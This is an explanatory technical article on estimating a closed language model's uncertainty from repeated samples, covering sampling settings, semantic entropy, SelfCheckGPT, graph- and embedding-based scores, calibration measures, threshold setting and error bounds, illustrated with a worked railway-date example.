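# Estimating a Closed Language Model's Uncertainty from Repeated Samples

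## What a closed model reveals and what is being estimated

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not its training supplied the facts, and its wrong answers, called hallucinations, often read exactly like its right ones. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give an answer a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be correct. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list what a system can do with such a number: decline to answer, check the claim against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a person.

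Many methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty need access to its weights or internal states. The provider of a closed model keeps these private and gives users only an interface that returns text. The research literature calls such a model "black-box". A user can still ask it the same question several times. If ten answers agree in meaning, the model has a settled answer to that question, and if they scatter, it does not. The method's usefulness depends on whether settled answers are also correct, which is an empirical question.

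### How a model draws an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three candidate tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

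| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Five independent draws all give Canberra about 13% of the time at temperature 1 and about 49% of the time at temperature 0.5, although the scores, and so what the model learned about Australia, are the same. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, because the ratio between two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), which stays above 1 whenever zᵢ is the larger score. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches 1. If the scores had put Sydney first, a low temperature would have made the model give that wrong answer more consistently.

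Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most probable down until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9 and the middle column above, Canberra and Sydney together reach 0.91, so Melbourne drops out and the other two rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. Google says its interface applies top-k first, then top-p, then draws with temperature. Google also offers a seed, a number meant to make the random draws repeatable, but promises only a best effort, so the same seed can still yield different text.

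The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. The probability of the answer's meaning is a better measure for judging uncertainty, because different strings can express the same meaning. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" mean the same thing, but each has its own probability. The probability of the meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. There are far too many to list, but repeated sampling can estimate the sum by counting how often the meaning appears.

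Models that reason before they answer add another source of randomness, because each request produces new reasoning and the answer depends on it. Suppose seven in ten reasoning runs end at Canberra and three at Sydney, and the model then gives the final word a probability of 0.99 each time. The token probability from a single reply would be 0.99. Asking ten times would give Canberra a share near 0.7, which better describes how the model behaves on that question.

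### What the interfaces expose in late 2026

Until recently, users of closed models could often set the temperature, and some interfaces also returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The leading providers have been withdrawing both. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepted temperature, top_p and log-probability requests only with its reasoning effort set to "none". At any other effort, or on the older GPT-5 models, a request that included them raised an error. The current GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't have this exception. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top_p and the log-probability fields as unsupported and instructs developers to leave them out.

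Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 reject requests with a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject them too. In August the company removed all three parameters from the main request methods of its Python library. For its strongest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the parameters, as on Claude Fable 5.1, and notes that the restriction also applies to Claude Opus 5. Some older models still accept non-default values, and a November entry in the release notes describes requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that use them.

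For Gemini 4, Google asks developers to remove temperature, top_p and top_k from their requests and to stop requesting more than one candidate answer at a time, so a user who wants ten samples has to send ten requests. Google had deprecated the three sampling parameters on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, explaining that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". Citing Google's guide, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the parameters but ignore them. A researcher who compared "low" and "high" temperature on these models would be comparing one setting with itself, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

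The practical effect of losing the temperature setting differs by provider. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1. The default on those models was already the maximum, so users lose only the ability to lower it. In general, though, a user of the newest closed models can resample at the provider's default but cannot raise the temperature to see whether an apparently firm answer changes. The user also cannot be sure what the default is, or that it stays the same from one model version to the next. A difference in spread between answers from Gemini 4 and answers from GPT-6.2 may therefore reflect different sampling settings as well as different knowledge.

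Users can still reword the question, ask the model to state its confidence, or change the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Since effort changes the distribution of answers, samples meant for comparison should use the same effort level. Anthropic says the interface for its top models never returns the raw chain of thought, only a summary at most. Users can therefore see disagreement between runs only if it appears in the final text.

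### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Researchers first used repeated sampling to get better answers, and uncertainty estimates were a by-product. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a model work through the same problem many times at a temperature above zero and kept the most common final answer. On arithmetic and common-sense problems, this was more accurate than a single attempt. They also found that accuracy tended to rise with the size of the majority, so an answer that won by a narrow vote was more likely to be wrong.

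Voting is easy when answers are numbers or letters, because any two either match or do not. Free text needs another method of comparison, because no two runs word a passage the same way. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write short biographies, drew more samples for the same prompt, and checked each sentence of the first text against them. They reasoned that a fact the model has learned will recur across samples, whereas an invented detail will change or be contradicted.

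*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for short answers to questions. The method groups sampled answers into clusters by meaning, using a separate entailment model to judge whether two answers imply each other, and computes the entropy over the clusters. The original version weighted each sample by its token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) included a variant that only counts the samples in each cluster, so it still works when an interface returns text without log-probabilities.

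The number of methods has grown quickly since. Wang and Zhang catalogue 35 for closed models and class 16 as sampling-based, meaning that these methods score the variation among repeated answers. The others use the model's stated confidence, its explanations, exchanges between several models, or a mixture of these, and many of them also sample repeatedly.

### A score for the question and a score for the answer

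Papers in this field use "uncertainty" for two different quantities. Wang and Zhang write the first as U(x), a score for how unstable the model's answers to a question x are. The second, C(x, y), is the confidence in a particular answer y, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose ten samples for the Australian question contain six Canberras and four Sydneys. Any formula for U(x) gives one number for the question, while C(x, Canberra) might be 0.6 and C(x, Sydney) 0.4 if each answer's confidence is its share of the samples. If an application shows its user one of the Sydneys, U(x) doesn't indicate that the model answered Canberra more often.

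Researchers who compute U(x) therefore need a rule for choosing which answer the score applies to. Wang and Zhang describe the usual rule, which is to generate the answer separately at a low temperature and then pair it with the score. This is not possible on a model whose temperature cannot be set. The natural substitute is to return an answer from the largest meaning cluster, but this slightly changes what a benchmark measures, since a majority answer can differ from a low-temperature one.

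A confidence score can rank answers well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well. Good ranking means that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Calibration means that each score matches the fraction of answers with that score that are correct, so about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | C = q) = q for every value q. A newspaper that has time to check only the tenth of its machine-written claims with the lowest confidence needs good ranking, while someone deciding whether a 5% risk of error justifies a delay needs calibration.

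Three measures recur in the literature, and six hypothetical answers show how they work. Each answer's confidence is the share of ten samples that agreed with it.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.9 | yes |
| C | 0.9 | no |
| D | 0.6 | yes |
| E | 0.6 | no |
| F | 0.3 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Three correct answers (A, B and D) and three wrong ones (C, E and F) make nine pairs. A and B each have higher confidence than E and F and tie with C, for 2.5 points each. D has higher confidence than F, ties with E and has lower confidence than C, for 1.5 points. The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Ties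 matter more here than in most statistics because a share of ten samples can take only a few values.

Expected calibration error measures how much confidence differs from accuracy. Analysts sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. In the bin at 0.9, two of three answers are correct, a gap of 0.233. In the bin at 0.6, one of two is correct, a gap of 0.1. The bin at 0.3 holds one answer, which is wrong, a gap of 0.3. The weighted average is (3 × 0.233 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.20. Published studies often use ten bins of equal width, but the result depends on that choice and is unstable when the bins hold few answers.

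The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In this example, the score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 6 = 0.24. It depends on both ranking and calibration. More than half of the total comes from C, the only wrong answer that nearly all the samples gave. Without C, the AUROC would be 0.92.

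A score that assigned 0.5 to all six answers would have a calibration error of zero, because half of them are correct, and an AUROC of 0.5, because it ranks none above another. Its Brier score would be 0.25, hardly worse than the 0.24 above. Squaring every confidence in the table lowers the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.13 but leaves the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Any conversion that preserves order leaves the AUROC unchanged, which is why Wang and Zhang can turn uncertainty scores into confidence scores before they compare methods. A poorly calibrated score can therefore be repaired by fitting a conversion on questions with known answers, but a score that ranks answers poorly mostly can't be repaired. Semantic entropy needs such a conversion before anyone can read it as a probability.

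### Two reasons why answers differ

Samples may vary because of the question or because of the model. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that comes from the question, for instance because it is ambiguous or has several right answers. Asked ten times to name a city on the Danube, a model might answer Vienna four times, Budapest three times, Belgrade twice and Ulm once. All four answers are correct, so the model need not settle on one, however much more it is trained.

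Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. "In which year did the railway reach Skagen, in the far north of Denmark?" has one right answer, but a model that never learned it might answer 1890 four times, 1889 three times, 1892 twice and 1879 once. These clusters have the same sizes as in the Danube example, so any formula that uses only cluster sizes gives both questions the same score. This does little harm on a benchmark of single-answer questions, but in ordinary use a high score may flag a good reply to an open question. Rewording the question can help to separate the cases. "Which national capital on the Danube lies furthest upstream?" leaves only Vienna, whereas a more precise wording of the Skagen question will not supply the missing date.

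The opposite mismatch is harder to correct. A model that hasn't learned the right answer can still show no spread if training made one wrong answer far more probable than any other. Ten samples then agree, so the dispersion is zero, and nothing in the returned text distinguishes this case from one where the model has learned the right answer.

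## How disagreement among samples becomes a score

Turning repeated answers into an uncertainty score takes five steps. A user samples n answers to one question, compares them in pairs, groups them by meaning or gives each pair a similarity weight, computes a number from the groups or weights, and picks a threshold above which an answer counts as doubtful. Published measures differ mainly in the middle three steps. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general framework for these steps that uses an answer's similarity to the other samples as a proxy for confidence that the answer is correct.

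The same example illustrates every measure below. Two models are each asked ten times what year the railway reached Skagen. The first answers 1890 six times, 1889 three times and 1892 once. The second answers 1890 all ten times.

Sampling needs some randomness, because answers drawn at temperature zero are almost all the same. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) warn that their measures give degenerate results in that case. For *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 and graded it for correctness.

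### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of outcomes. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy over strings can mislead because different strings can mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows this with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

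Their method therefore groups the answers first, putting two together if each implies, or entails, the other. An entailment model labels the relation from one text to another as entailment, contradiction or neutral. "1890" alone isn't a statement and can't imply anything, so the program attaches the question to each answer before comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters and runs much faster than the models whose answers it compares. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, prompted with the question and both answers, because its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

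The program groups the answers in order. The first answer forms a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if it judges that the two entail each other. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one. If the six answers of 1890 come first, then the three of 1889 and then 1892, this takes 12 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

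This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models' judgments do not always follow that rule. Suppose the tenth answer is "around 1890" instead of 1892, and the entailment model classifies it as equivalent to both 1890 and 1889. If "around 1890" comes first in the list, all ten answers join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If an answer of 1890 comes first, the split is 7 and 3 and the entropy is 0.61. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order of comparison can matter, but they noticed no problem when they inspected the clusters.

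They also checked the entailment model by hand on 300 examples from each of two question sets. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and about 95% on CoQA (questions answered from a supplied passage). If errors were independent, a model with 92.7% accuracy would get all 12 comparisons in the Skagen example right only about 40% of the time. Errors probably concentrate on a few hard pairs, so they affect fewer questions than they would if they were independent. The entailment model's accuracy also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy on 100 hand-checked judgements was 61%.

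### Shares, counts and entropy

Once the answers are in clusters, the simplest confidence score is the share of the largest one. Writing pₖ for the share of samples in cluster k, the matching uncertainty score is

U = 1 − max pₖ

which is 0.4 for the Skagen answers and 0 for the ten identical ones. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, use this form as a baseline. It comes straight from majority voting, and it ignores how the minority answers divide. The number of clusters, K, has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how large each cluster is. The Skagen answers form three clusters, and so would a set in which eight answers agreed and the other two each stood alone.

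Discrete semantic entropy uses all the shares:

U = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For the 6-3-1 split, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Several splits of ten answers show where the three scores differ.

| Cluster sizes | One minus largest share | Clusters | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 6, 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |
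| 6, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.09 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 1.23 |
| ten single answers | 0.9 | 10 | 2.30 |

The last two splits with a majority of six illustrate the choice. Entropy is higher when the other four answers are scattered than when they fall on only one or two alternatives. The leading answer has the same support in each case, so whether the difference should affect the score depends on what the score is used for.

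The discrete version uses counts instead of token probabilities, in effect treating every sampled answer as equally probable. As the number of samples grows, each cluster's share of them approaches its true probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly with ten samples.

### Checking one answer against the others

Entropy scores the question, whereas *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a particular response by comparing it with N further samples. The paper uses a response generated at temperature 0 and 20 samples generated at temperature 1. The method doesn't compare the samples with one another, so it needs no clusters.

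Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. The most direct one prompts a language model with a sample and a sentence and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence i is the average over the samples:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

When the judging model checks the sentence "The railway reached Skagen in 1890" against the ten Skagen answers, it replies "yes" six times and "no" four times, for a score of 0.4. With 1892 in place of 1890, the sentence scores 0.9. For a sentence with a single fact, the score is one minus the share of samples that agree with it. The judging model has to be capable enough for this task. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) replied with a plain yes or no 98% of the time, while a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA failed.

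A cheaper version uses an entailment model, with the sample as the first text and the sentence as the second. It takes the model's raw scores for entailment, zₑ, and contradiction, z_c, and drops the neutral label:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(z_c) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c))

Dropping the neutral label matters for samples that never mention the fact. Their entailment and contradiction scores may both be low, and the ratio then depends on a small difference between them. In the prompt version, the right reply for these samples is "no", because a text that omits a fact does not support it. A true detail that the model includes in only a few of its samples can therefore look invented.

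The other three comparisons need no such judgement of support:

- The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers each one from the response and again from every sample, and counts the mismatches. In the Skagen example four of ten samples would mismatch, again 0.4. A refinement gives less weight to questions that a sample cannot answer.
- The BERTScore version, named after a measure of textual similarity, finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages those similarities and subtracts the result from 1.
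- The n-gram version estimates word probabilities from the samples plus the response, and takes the largest value of −ln p among the words of the sentence. Suppose all eleven texts are six-word sentences that differ only in the year, 66 words in total. If the response gives 1890, that word occurs seven times and the score is −ln(7/66) = 2.24. If the response gives 1892, the word occurs twice and the score is 3.50.

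A passage's score is the average of its sentences' scores. One sentence can mix true and false details, so later methods split long texts into single claims.

### Scores from a graph of similarities

Lin and colleagues keep every pairwise comparison instead of grouping the answers into clusters. They treat the n answers as points in a graph and connect each pair with a weight wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. One choice of weight is an entailment model's probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over both directions. A perfect entailment model would give two Skagen answers a weight of 1 if they state the same year and 0 if they state different years.

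The degree of an answer, dᵢ, is the sum of its weights, including a weight of 1 with itself. The degree score is

U = 1 − (1/n²) Σᵢ dᵢ

The six answers of 1890 each have degree 6, the three of 1889 each have degree 3, and the one of 1892 has degree 1. The degrees sum to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so the score is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, give different years. Ten identical answers score 0. The method also gives each answer a confidence, dᵢ/n, which is 0.6 for 1890, 0.3 for 1889 and 0.1 for 1892.

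A second score estimates the number of meanings. It uses the normalised Laplacian of the graph, the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where W holds the weights, D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees and I is the identity matrix. A standard theorem says that the eigenvalue 0 of this matrix occurs once for each connected part of the graph. The eigenvalue score turns that fact into a count that can take fractional values:

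U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

For the Skagen answers, the eigenvalues are three zeros and seven ones, so the score is 3. Ten identical answers give one zero and the minimum score of 1. With a perfect judge, the eigenvalue score always equals the cluster count, but with real weights it falls between whole numbers. In examples from Lin and colleagues, ten answers to a question about the members of Pink Floyd scored slightly above 2, and the answers to a question about the death of the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6.

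Eccentricity, the third score, gives each answer a position in space and measures how far the answers lie from their average. The coordinates of answer j are the jth entries of the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. If vⱼ is that position and v̄ the mean position, then

U = √( Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − v̄‖² )

and the confidence of answer j is −‖vⱼ − v̄‖. With three eigenvectors, an answer of 1890 lies 0.26 from the centre, an answer of 1889 lies 0.48 away and the answer of 1892 lies 0.95 away. The total is √2, or 1.41. Under perfect grouping the total always works out as √(K − 1), so it too depends only on the number of clusters, though the distances for single answers still reflect cluster size. The number of eigenvectors has to follow the graph. Ten identical answers score 0 with one eigenvector, but with three they would also score 1.41. Wang and Zhang define the total differently, as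 the mean of the distances, which gives 0.39 for the Skagen answers. Two programs that both report "eccentricity" may thus produce numbers on different scales and, for some sets of answers, in a different order.

### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy treats any two clusters as equally far apart. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "apple", "granny smith" and "house". Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house", even though the first two are close in meaning. The paper's method combines the graph with an entropy.

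It starts from a weight for each pair of answers, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. Wang and Zhang average the two directions, a convention that the figures below follow. From the weights it builds the plain Laplacian L = D − W and then the heat kernel

K = exp(−tL)

The name comes from physics. If one answer in the graph starts out hot, K describes how far the heat has spread to the others after time t, and it spreads faster along heavier connections. After rescaling K so that its diagonal entries sum to 1, the method computes the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum theory that applies the usual entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix:

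U = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

At t = 0 no heat has moved, so every answer counts as separate and any ten answers score ln 10 = 2.30. As t grows, answers that give the same year merge. If the entailment model labels different years as contradictions, the score for the Skagen answers falls towards their discrete semantic entropy, 0.90. At t = 1 the Skagen answers score 1.06, and ten identical answers score below 0.01.

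Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure generalises semantic entropy. For any clustering, they build a matrix with one block per cluster and fill each block with the cluster's probability divided by the cluster's size. Each block has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the cluster's probability, so the von Neumann entropy of the whole matrix is the semantic entropy. With other matrices, the measure distinguishes sets of answers that have the same semantic entropy. This makes it more expressive, but only benchmarks can show whether a given choice of weights and t predicts errors better.

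The choice of t can reverse a ranking. When ten answers neither entail nor contradict one another, every connection between them has a weight of 0.5. At t = 1 the heat spreads across those connections, and although no two of the ten answers agree, the set scores 0.34, well below the 1.06 of the Skagen answers. Nikitin and colleagues warn that entropy collapses quickly when t is large. They choose t by plotting the entropy of artificial graphs as connections are added, and found that values chosen this way ranked methods about as well as values tuned on labelled questions.

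### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model, an encoder, computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest score of this type, which Wang and Zhang call semantic embedding uncertainty, is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of different answers:

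U = 1 − (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

If the embeddings of the three years were at right angles, 27 of the 45 pairs of Skagen answers would have a cosine of 0 and the other 18 a cosine of 1, for a score of 0.60. The degree score is lower, at 0.54, only because it also compares each answer with itself.

Nguyen and colleagues object to clustering because one answer may plausibly fit several clusters. They scale each embedding to length 1, find the mean embedding ū, and add up the distances from it:

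U = Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − ū‖₁

The subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. If each of the three years lies along its own coordinate axis, 1890 is 0.8 from the mean, 1889 is 1.4 away and 1892 is 1.8 away. The radial dispersion score for this sample is therefore 10.8, while ten identical texts score 0. The score grows with the sample size and depends on the encoder's coordinate system, so scores are comparable only when both stay fixed.

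The main alternative is the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the average squared Euclidean distance from the mean. For embeddings of length 1, it equals 1 − ‖ū‖², which is 0.54 in the example, and always matches a degree score that uses cosines as weights. Nguyen and colleagues prove that radial dispersion is never smaller than the trace. They argue that when groups of answers point in opposite directions, the mean embedding shrinks to zero and the trace stays at its maximum of 1, while radial dispersion can still vary. They call this case prevalent, but it seems unlikely to be common, because answers to one question share a topic and usually many words.

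Some measures of spread miss disagreement altogether. Wang and Zhang describe one that projects the embeddings onto a plane, finds clusters, draws the smallest convex polygon around each cluster and adds up the areas. If the six answers of 1890 are worded identically, and so are the three of 1889, each group is a single point with no area. The method discards the lone 1892 as noise. The total area is zero, the same as for ten identical answers.

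### Where the comparison goes wrong

All the figures for the Skagen example so far assume that the comparison step makes no mistakes. One common cause of mistakes is extra detail in some answers. Suppose two of the six answers of "1890" instead read "July 1890". "July 1890" entails "1890" but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in separate clusters. The split becomes 4-3-2-1 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28, although every sample still gives the same year as before. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Semantic entropy flagged the answer as unreliable even though the dates were consistent and the reference answer was 1998.

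Soft measures, which use weights between 0 and 1, are less affected when entailment holds in only one direction. If the entailment probability is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, the average is 0.5, so the two wordings stay partly connected in the graph. Kernel language entropy counts the reverse direction as neutral, which raises the weight to 0.75.

| Score | Ten answers of 1890 | 6-3-1 split | Same split, two answers "July 1890" |
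|---|---|---|---|
| One minus largest share | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cluster count | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| SelfCheckGPT prompt score of "1890" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Degree score | 0 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Eigenvalue score | 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Kernel language entropy, t = 1 | below 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

The SelfCheckGPT score stays at 0.40 because "July 1890" supports the sentence with 1890. However, the comparison runs in only one direction, so the score depends on which text the user checks. Four samples that say only "1890" do not support "July 1890", so a sentence with "July 1890" would score 0.80. The higher score is reasonable here, since only two of the ten samples mention July.

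Another remedy is to loosen the rule for clustering answers. In an experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule groups "July 1890" with "1890". It would also group "March 1890" with "1890", and because "March 1890" contradicts "July 1890", the clusters would depend on which answer came first.

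Partial overlap is a related difficulty. Lin and colleagues use the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. A hard cluster has to treat them as one or the other, while a graph weight can fall in between. Wang and Zhang list further scores built on this idea. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy works directly on the entailment probabilities sᵢⱼ:

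U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

The constant τ controls how much close neighbours dominate. With τ = 1, the Skagen answers score −2.87 and ten identical answers score −3.30, so a higher score still means less certainty, even though the values are negative. Semantic structural entropy keeps the direction of each entailment and searches for a hierarchy among the answers, which suits cases where one answer is a more detailed version of another.

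A soft correction can also have unwanted effects. The semantic inconsistency index keeps the clusters but multiplies each share pₖ by the average cosine similarity within the cluster before computing the entropy, with the aim of raising the score when a cluster is loose. If the average similarity is 0.8, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.48 and its entropy term rises from 0.31 to 0.35. But a share of 0.3 becomes 0.24 and its term falls from 0.36 to 0.34, so looseness in a small cluster makes the model look slightly more certain.

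Overall, Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure made more difference than whether the score was then computed from degree, eigenvalues or eccentricity. They also tried weights equal to one minus the probability of contradiction. In one example, ten answers to why the plague in Athens was so devastating included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These answers hardly contradict one another, so the contradiction-based eigenvalue score was low. Entailment-based weights correctly showed high uncertainty.

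Jaccard similarity, which measures word overlap, is the crudest similarity measure tested. It divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "The railway reached Skagen in 1890" and the same sentence with 1889 share five of seven words and score 0.71. The original sentence and the bare answer "1890" share one of six and score 0.17, although they mean the same thing.

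Embeddings reduce this problem, but they can still rate two answers as similar when a date or name differs. Suppose an encoder gives sentences that differ only in the year a cosine of 0.95. The average embedding distance for the 6-3-1 split is then 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the second model varies the wording of its ten answers of 1890 more, with an average cosine of 0.90, its score is 0.10. The model that never changes its answer would look less certain than the one that gives three different years. Wang and Zhang caution that similar responses may differ in crucial details, but they do not measure how often this happens. Soft weights do not help, because the error is already in the similarity. An entailment model is more likely to separate the answers, since 1889 and 1890 contradict each other when the question asks for a single year. This is a good reason to prefer entailment, or an exact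 comparison of the extracted year, to general-purpose embeddings for short factual answers.

### Setting a threshold

A reader can't tell from any of these scores alone when to distrust an answer. The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats for ten samples but 1.61 for five, and Lin and colleagues note that an eccentricity confidence of 10 or 0.4 means little to a reader. Setting a threshold requires questions with known answers, scored with the same model, number of samples and comparison method.

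Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, used two criteria for choosing a threshold. They studied open-weight models that answer questions about images, but the criteria apply equally to text. The first picks the threshold that makes the most correct decisions on a small labelled set, where a correct decision means flagging a wrong answer or passing a right one. They used up to 60 questions from each benchmark to pick this threshold and then kept it fixed. The second looks for the threshold that passes the most answers while keeping the error rate among them at or below a chosen limit r.

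The six hypothetical answers used earlier to explain AUROC show how the criteria differ. Three had confidence 0.9, with one wrong; two had 0.6, with one wrong; and the last had 0.3 and was wrong. Accepting only the top three gives four correct decisions out of six, and so does accepting the top five, so the two options tie on the first criterion. With an error budget of 40%, the system can answer five questions, but with a budget of 20% it can answer none, because one of the three answers at 0.9 is wrong.

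A small labelled set also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If a system answers all 20 test questions correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Checking a 5% error budget therefore takes many more than a few dozen labelled questions.

With ten answers, discrete semantic entropy can take at most 42 values, because there are only 42 possible combinations of cluster sizes. On multiple-choice questions, Seifi and colleagues found that ten samples formed only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, even at temperature 1. Many questions therefore tie at an entropy of exactly zero, and no threshold can separate them.

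## What theory proves about agreement and error

Setting a threshold requires questions with known answers, but disagreement among samples can put a minimum on the error rate without them. If a question has only one correct answer, samples that disagree can't all be right. Agreement doesn't put a maximum on the error rate, so treating it as a sign of correctness requires a further assumption about the model and its training.

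### A minimum error rate

Let e be the probability that a randomly drawn answer is wrong, and D the probability that two independent draws differ in meaning. When two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one of two draws is wrong cannot exceed e + e, so

D ≤ 2e, or e ≥ D / 2

The largest meaning cluster gives another minimum. At most one cluster holds the correct meaning, so a random draw cannot be right more often than the largest cluster comes up:

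e ≥ 1 − max pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of cluster k, which the shares in a sample only estimate. Suppose the first Skagen model's true probabilities are 0.6 for 1890, 0.3 for 1889 and 0.1 for 1892. Then D is 0.54, equal to the degree score for the Skagen answers, the pair bound is 0.27, and the largest-cluster bound is 0.4. The actual error rate is 0.4 if the right year is 1890, 0.7 if it is 1889, 0.9 if it is 1892, and 1 if the model never gives the right year.

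The largest-cluster bound is always at least as high as the pair bound. If the largest cluster has probability m, two draws agree at least m² of the time, so the probability that they disagree is D ≤ 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m). The pair bound is useful because it doesn't require clustering. With two samples for each of many questions, half the disagreement rate estimates a lower bound on the average error.

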